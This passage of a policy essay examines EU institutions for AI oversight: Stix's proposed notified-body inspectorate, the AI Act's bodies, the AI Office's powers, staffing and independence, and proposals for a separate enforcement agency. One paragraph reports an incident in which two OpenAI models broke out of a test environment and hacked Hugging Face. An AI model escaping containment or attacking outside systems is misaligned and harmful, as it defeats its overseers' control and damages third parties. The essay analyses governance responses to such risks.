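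The agency could enter a notified body's offices and see its test records, its staff's qualifications and its contracts with manufacturers, without having to justify each visit. Stix argues that a narrow mandate makes an investigator's powers clearer, and this agency would inspect only notified bodies. Manufacturers' only duty to the agency would be to hand over a certified product for retesting. The agency would not impose penalties. It would send its findings to the national authority that had authorised the notified body, which would have three months to suspend the body or explain publicly why not. If the EU accepted certificates from assessors in other countries, it should insist on the same right of inspection there.

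**Equipment.** Records can show that an assessor followed the procedure, but not that the procedure catches dangerous products. The agency should therefore build products with known faults and submit them under the names of ordinary-looking companies. Suppose it sends each notified body 20 of these products, and a competent assessor misses one fault in ten. Such an assessor would miss six or more only about 1% of the time, so six misses would be a serious warning. With just five products, a competent assessor would miss two or more about 8% of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. If the agency tests dozens of notified bodies, a competent one could still miss six faults by chance, so a bad score should lead to an inspection and not directly to a suspension.

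Running a finished program that reads X-rays takes far less computing power than training a large model, so the agency wouldn't need a supercomputer. Good data would be harder to get, because the agency would need X-rays that neither the manufacturers nor the assessors had seen. It would also need legal permission to submit products under false names, so the people drafting its founding law should talk to engineers before they finish.

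**Staff.** If there were 40 notified bodies and the agency visited each one every two years, it would make 20 visits a year. If each visit took four inspectors six weeks, that would be 480 weeks of work a year, or about 11 full-time inspectors. Statisticians, lawyers, administrators and engineers to build the faulty products might bring the total to 40 staff. Giving each member state one post would fill 27 of those 40 posts, so the agency should hire on merit and cap the number of staff from any one country.

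For specialist questions, the agency could keep a list of outside experts, such as radiologists for the X-ray software, who would declare their interests before each case. Inspectors would be harder to find. Many of the people who best understand product assessment work for notified bodies or for the manufacturers that pay those bodies. The agency would have to hire some of these people and keep them away from their former employers' files for several years.

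## How the paper was received and what the EU built

The public response to Stix's paper was friendly but small. She announced it in *How can we build institutions for AI governance?*, a post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, that has received two comments. One, from October 2021, thanks her for sharing the work. In the other, from December 2025, Niels Bellens praises the three questions, recommends Bellens's own framework for auditing AI, and asks what exactly such institutions should supervise. That is a fair question, because Stix's roles describe what an institution does but mostly leave open what it acts on.

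In November 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an international non-profit, published a summary of the paper by the researcher Angshuman Kaushik and reprinted it in its February 2022 report. Kaushik liked the practical approach and thought the paper gave others a framework to start from. Neither the comments nor the summary tests Stix's argument.

Maas and Villalobos (2023) sort the options differently in *International AI Institutions*, which reviews proposals for international bodies under seven models. Two of these, building scientific consensus and coordinating policy, roughly match Stix's analyser and coordinator roles. There are also separate models for enforcement, which Stix left out, and for emergency response, which has no counterpart among her roles. The proposal they credit to Stix is a separate one, for a "European Artificial Intelligence megaproject".

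### The bodies under the AI Act

When Stix published her paper, the draft AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. The Parliament and the Council added such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel recounts in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). An agency built around the 2021 draft would have had no mandate for the models that now worry regulators most. This supports Stix's view that governments can't foresee which frameworks they will need.

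In its June 2023 negotiating position, the Parliament asked for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The Commission instead created the European AI Office inside itself, by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). This was about six months before the AI Act came into force. The Commission could move quickly because it needed no new law to reorganise its own departments. Stix had suggested that founding an institution might be quicker than changing an old one, but the EU set up its supervisor as an office within an existing institution.

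| Body | Main task | Closest of Stix's roles |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Board | Brings together representatives of the member states | Coordinator |
| Scientific panel | Advises on general-purpose models and their risks | Analyser |
| Advisory forum | Gives the views of companies, researchers and civil society | Analyser, in a small way |
| National authorities | Supervise high-risk systems | Investigator |
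| European AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and helps to coordinate the rest | Investigator and coordinator, with the power to enforce |

The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included the Board, the national authorities and the notified bodies, five months before Stix's paper appeared. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that she influenced the Act.

The EU gave two of the jobs she imagined for her agency to the Commission and the member states. She wanted an independent developer to propose new entries for the list of high-risk systems, but the Commission kept the power to amend that list. She also wanted an investigator above the member states to check the notified bodies. Under the Act, each member state monitors the bodies it has authorised, and the Commission can investigate one only when there are doubts about it, which is weaker than routine inspection.

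Some parts of the system have also taken longer to set up than others. The scientific panel has 60 members, whose two-year terms began only in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, a post on a software vendor's blog. The member states are further behind. Each had to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

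### What the European AI Office can do

The Office received its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Gao adds that the Office can have a model taken off the market.

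The Commission opened three channels for outside information at the same time. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the Office's sole authority. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially. Stix thought an investigator could either respond to requests or act on its own initiative, and the Office can do both.

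The AI Office used its powers early, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An incident in July had already exposed a gap in the mandate. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and even those might not have been enough. The Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before it releases a model, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, according to a *New York Times* report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Stix advised founders to give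 an investigator a legal right to internal documents, but that right is of little use when the law exempts the activity under investigation.

The Office is also short of people. It has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

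The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA, offers a rough comparison. Bruegel expects it to employ slightly more than 400 people to supervise 40 large financial groups. Only about half of them will supervise the groups directly, or about five per group. If the AI Office has 10 to 14 model providers to watch, its 36 to 40 specialists come to about three or four per provider. By this measure, the Office is short of staff, but by less than Pour Demain's target suggests. It would still have little spare capacity if two providers had serious incidents in the same month.

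The EU has meanwhile changed the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and negotiators agreed on the AI part in May 2026. According to Gao, this delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who have not consented. The delay does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare pointed out during the negotiations.

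The Omnibus also seems to have widened the Office's remit. The Commission had proposed that the Office, rather than national authorities, should supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*, the final deal gave the Office more to supervise but left areas such as financial services, criminal justice and border control to the member states. FoxxeLabs is a weak source on legal questions, so the exact boundary needs checking against the official text. If its account is right, the Office has taken on more work with roughly the same number of specialists.

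### Whether the Office is independent

By Stix's criteria, the Office now has good access to companies' files and some ability to check their technical claims. Its independence is harder to judge. It is independent of the AI companies it investigates in the narrow sense that they don't control it. But it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where many of those companies are based. The Commission can also move the Office's head, who is one of its officials, to another post. AMLA's chair is much better protected, because the Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the post.

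The Office is also funded differently from AMLA, which charges fees to the firms it supervises. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the Office depends on the Commission's budget.

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, argue that politics has already affected how the Commission enforces other digital laws. In 2025, after American tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the most powerful platforms. In early 2026, they write, von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that officials had already prepared. These delays are specific enough to take seriously, although Kai Zenner is hardly a neutral observer,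 because he works for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

None of these cases concerns the AI Act. In March 2026, Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced any of its three main digital laws, though the Commission had made only a few decisions and the AI Act's model rules were not yet enforceable. Bruegel also points out that there is little evidence to examine when the Commission doesn't open an investigation. Pressure to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology could also lead the Commission to punish foreign firms too harshly.

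Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help. The EU gains from enforcing its rules, and American companies lose a smaller amount. A trade war hurts both sides, and the EU loses more from it than it gains from enforcement. As an illustration, suppose the EU gains 3 and the US loses 2 from enforcement, and each loses 5 from a trade war. If the US can convince the EU that it will retaliate, the EU expects −2 from enforcing and 0 from giving in, so it gives in. Now suppose an independent agency enforces the rules and the Commission cannot stop it. The US ends up at −2 if it does nothing and −7 if it retaliates, so its threat becomes pointless.

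The argument's weak point is its assumption that the US threatens in order to get its way and stops when it can't. In the first case the US carries out its threat even at a cost to itself, while in the second it backs down because of that cost. If it carried out the threat in both cases, independence would leave the EU at −2, which is worse than giving in. Yet Bruegel itself reports that in January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over an investigation by Ofcom, whose decisions the British government doesn't control. An American government could also press the EU to change the agency's founding law. That would be slower than pressing the Commission to delay a fine, and the extra time has some value, but the agency would still be exposed to American pressure.

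Research on existing regulators moderately supports making them independent. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that authorities with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other studies it cites found that this benefit disappears when independence exists only on paper. Reputation is an imperfect measure of quality, and competition authorities do different work from people who test AI models, so I would not expect the effect to be the same size for an AI testing body.

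### Calls for a separate agency

In September 2026 Zenner and Koomen proposed a Digital Enforcement Agency that would take over enforcement against model providers and the largest platforms. The agency would investigate, inspect and impose fines, and its board members would have fixed terms. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules. Zenner and Koomen would create the agency by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes and already has offices, accounts and personnel procedures in Brussels.

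That agency's history does not fit easily with Stix's view that institutions are hard to change. By their account, it began in 2005 with health and food safety, added consumer and agricultural programmes in 2014, and gave up some of its work for digital, industrial and space programmes in 2021. It may have changed so easily because it only managed programmes and had no specialist constituency to defend its old tasks. Converting it would also save less work than it might seem, because an executive agency cannot legally enforce rules against private companies. The EU would need to pass a new founding law and amend the digital laws themselves.

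Cost is a common objection. Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of whom could come from the Commission. But some of those 350 posts are only planned, so part of the saving depends on future hiring.

Another worry is that a new agency could add to the overlap between EU bodies. Zenner and Koomen count 315 bodies at EU level that play some part in carrying out 171 digital laws. A new agency would reduce the overlap only if the Commission's enforcement teams moved into it. Commission insiders reply that policy and enforcement work better in the same organisation, but Zenner and Koomen note that the AI Office and the teams for the two platform laws have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes even though they are all part of the Commission.

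National governments have their own reasons to resist. Ireland guards its position as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities. Zenner and Koomen's proposal to leave domestic cases to national authorities should soften this resistance. Governments may also be less united in resisting than they were, since ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel.

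The legal objection goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the European Court of Justice that prevents EU institutions from giving outside bodies discretion so broad that it amounts to making policy. In 2014 the Court relaxed this limit in a case about the EU's securities regulator, allowing an agency some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can review its decisions. AMLA, which can fine banks, depends on this looser reading. An AI agency could probably check, with little legal risk, whether a provider had kept its documents up to date. Deciding whether the provider had done enough to prevent a large-scale accident involves more judgment, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to challenge the decision.

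Bruegel thinks moving enforcement out of the Commission carries less legal risk for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act. It still advises against moving AI enforcement for now, because the rules are changing quickly and the officials revising them need the knowledge of those enforcing them. Bruegel would start with an agency for the Digital Services Act, where political pressure is greatest and the rules are more settled. Zenner and Koomen answer that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years by the time their agency begins. That is a reasonable answer for general-purpose models, but the EU has shown with the Omnibus how readily it will reopen the Act.

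In November 2026, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for more European capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Expanding the Commission's AI Office with more evaluators and better equipment might meet some of that demand, but it would not protect the Office from the Commission's own trade policy.

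The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. Stix forecast that a European AI Agency would be on the horizon by about 2031. That may well come true in the loose sense that an agency is in prospect, but one is much less likely to be open and working by then. AMLA needs about four years from its founding law to full operation. If the Commission proposed an AI agency straight after the 2029 review and lawmakers took two years to agree, a similar set-up period would last until 2035. Zenner and Koomen's route through the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 would be faster, but the Commission would have to propose giving up some of its own powers before the reviews are finished.
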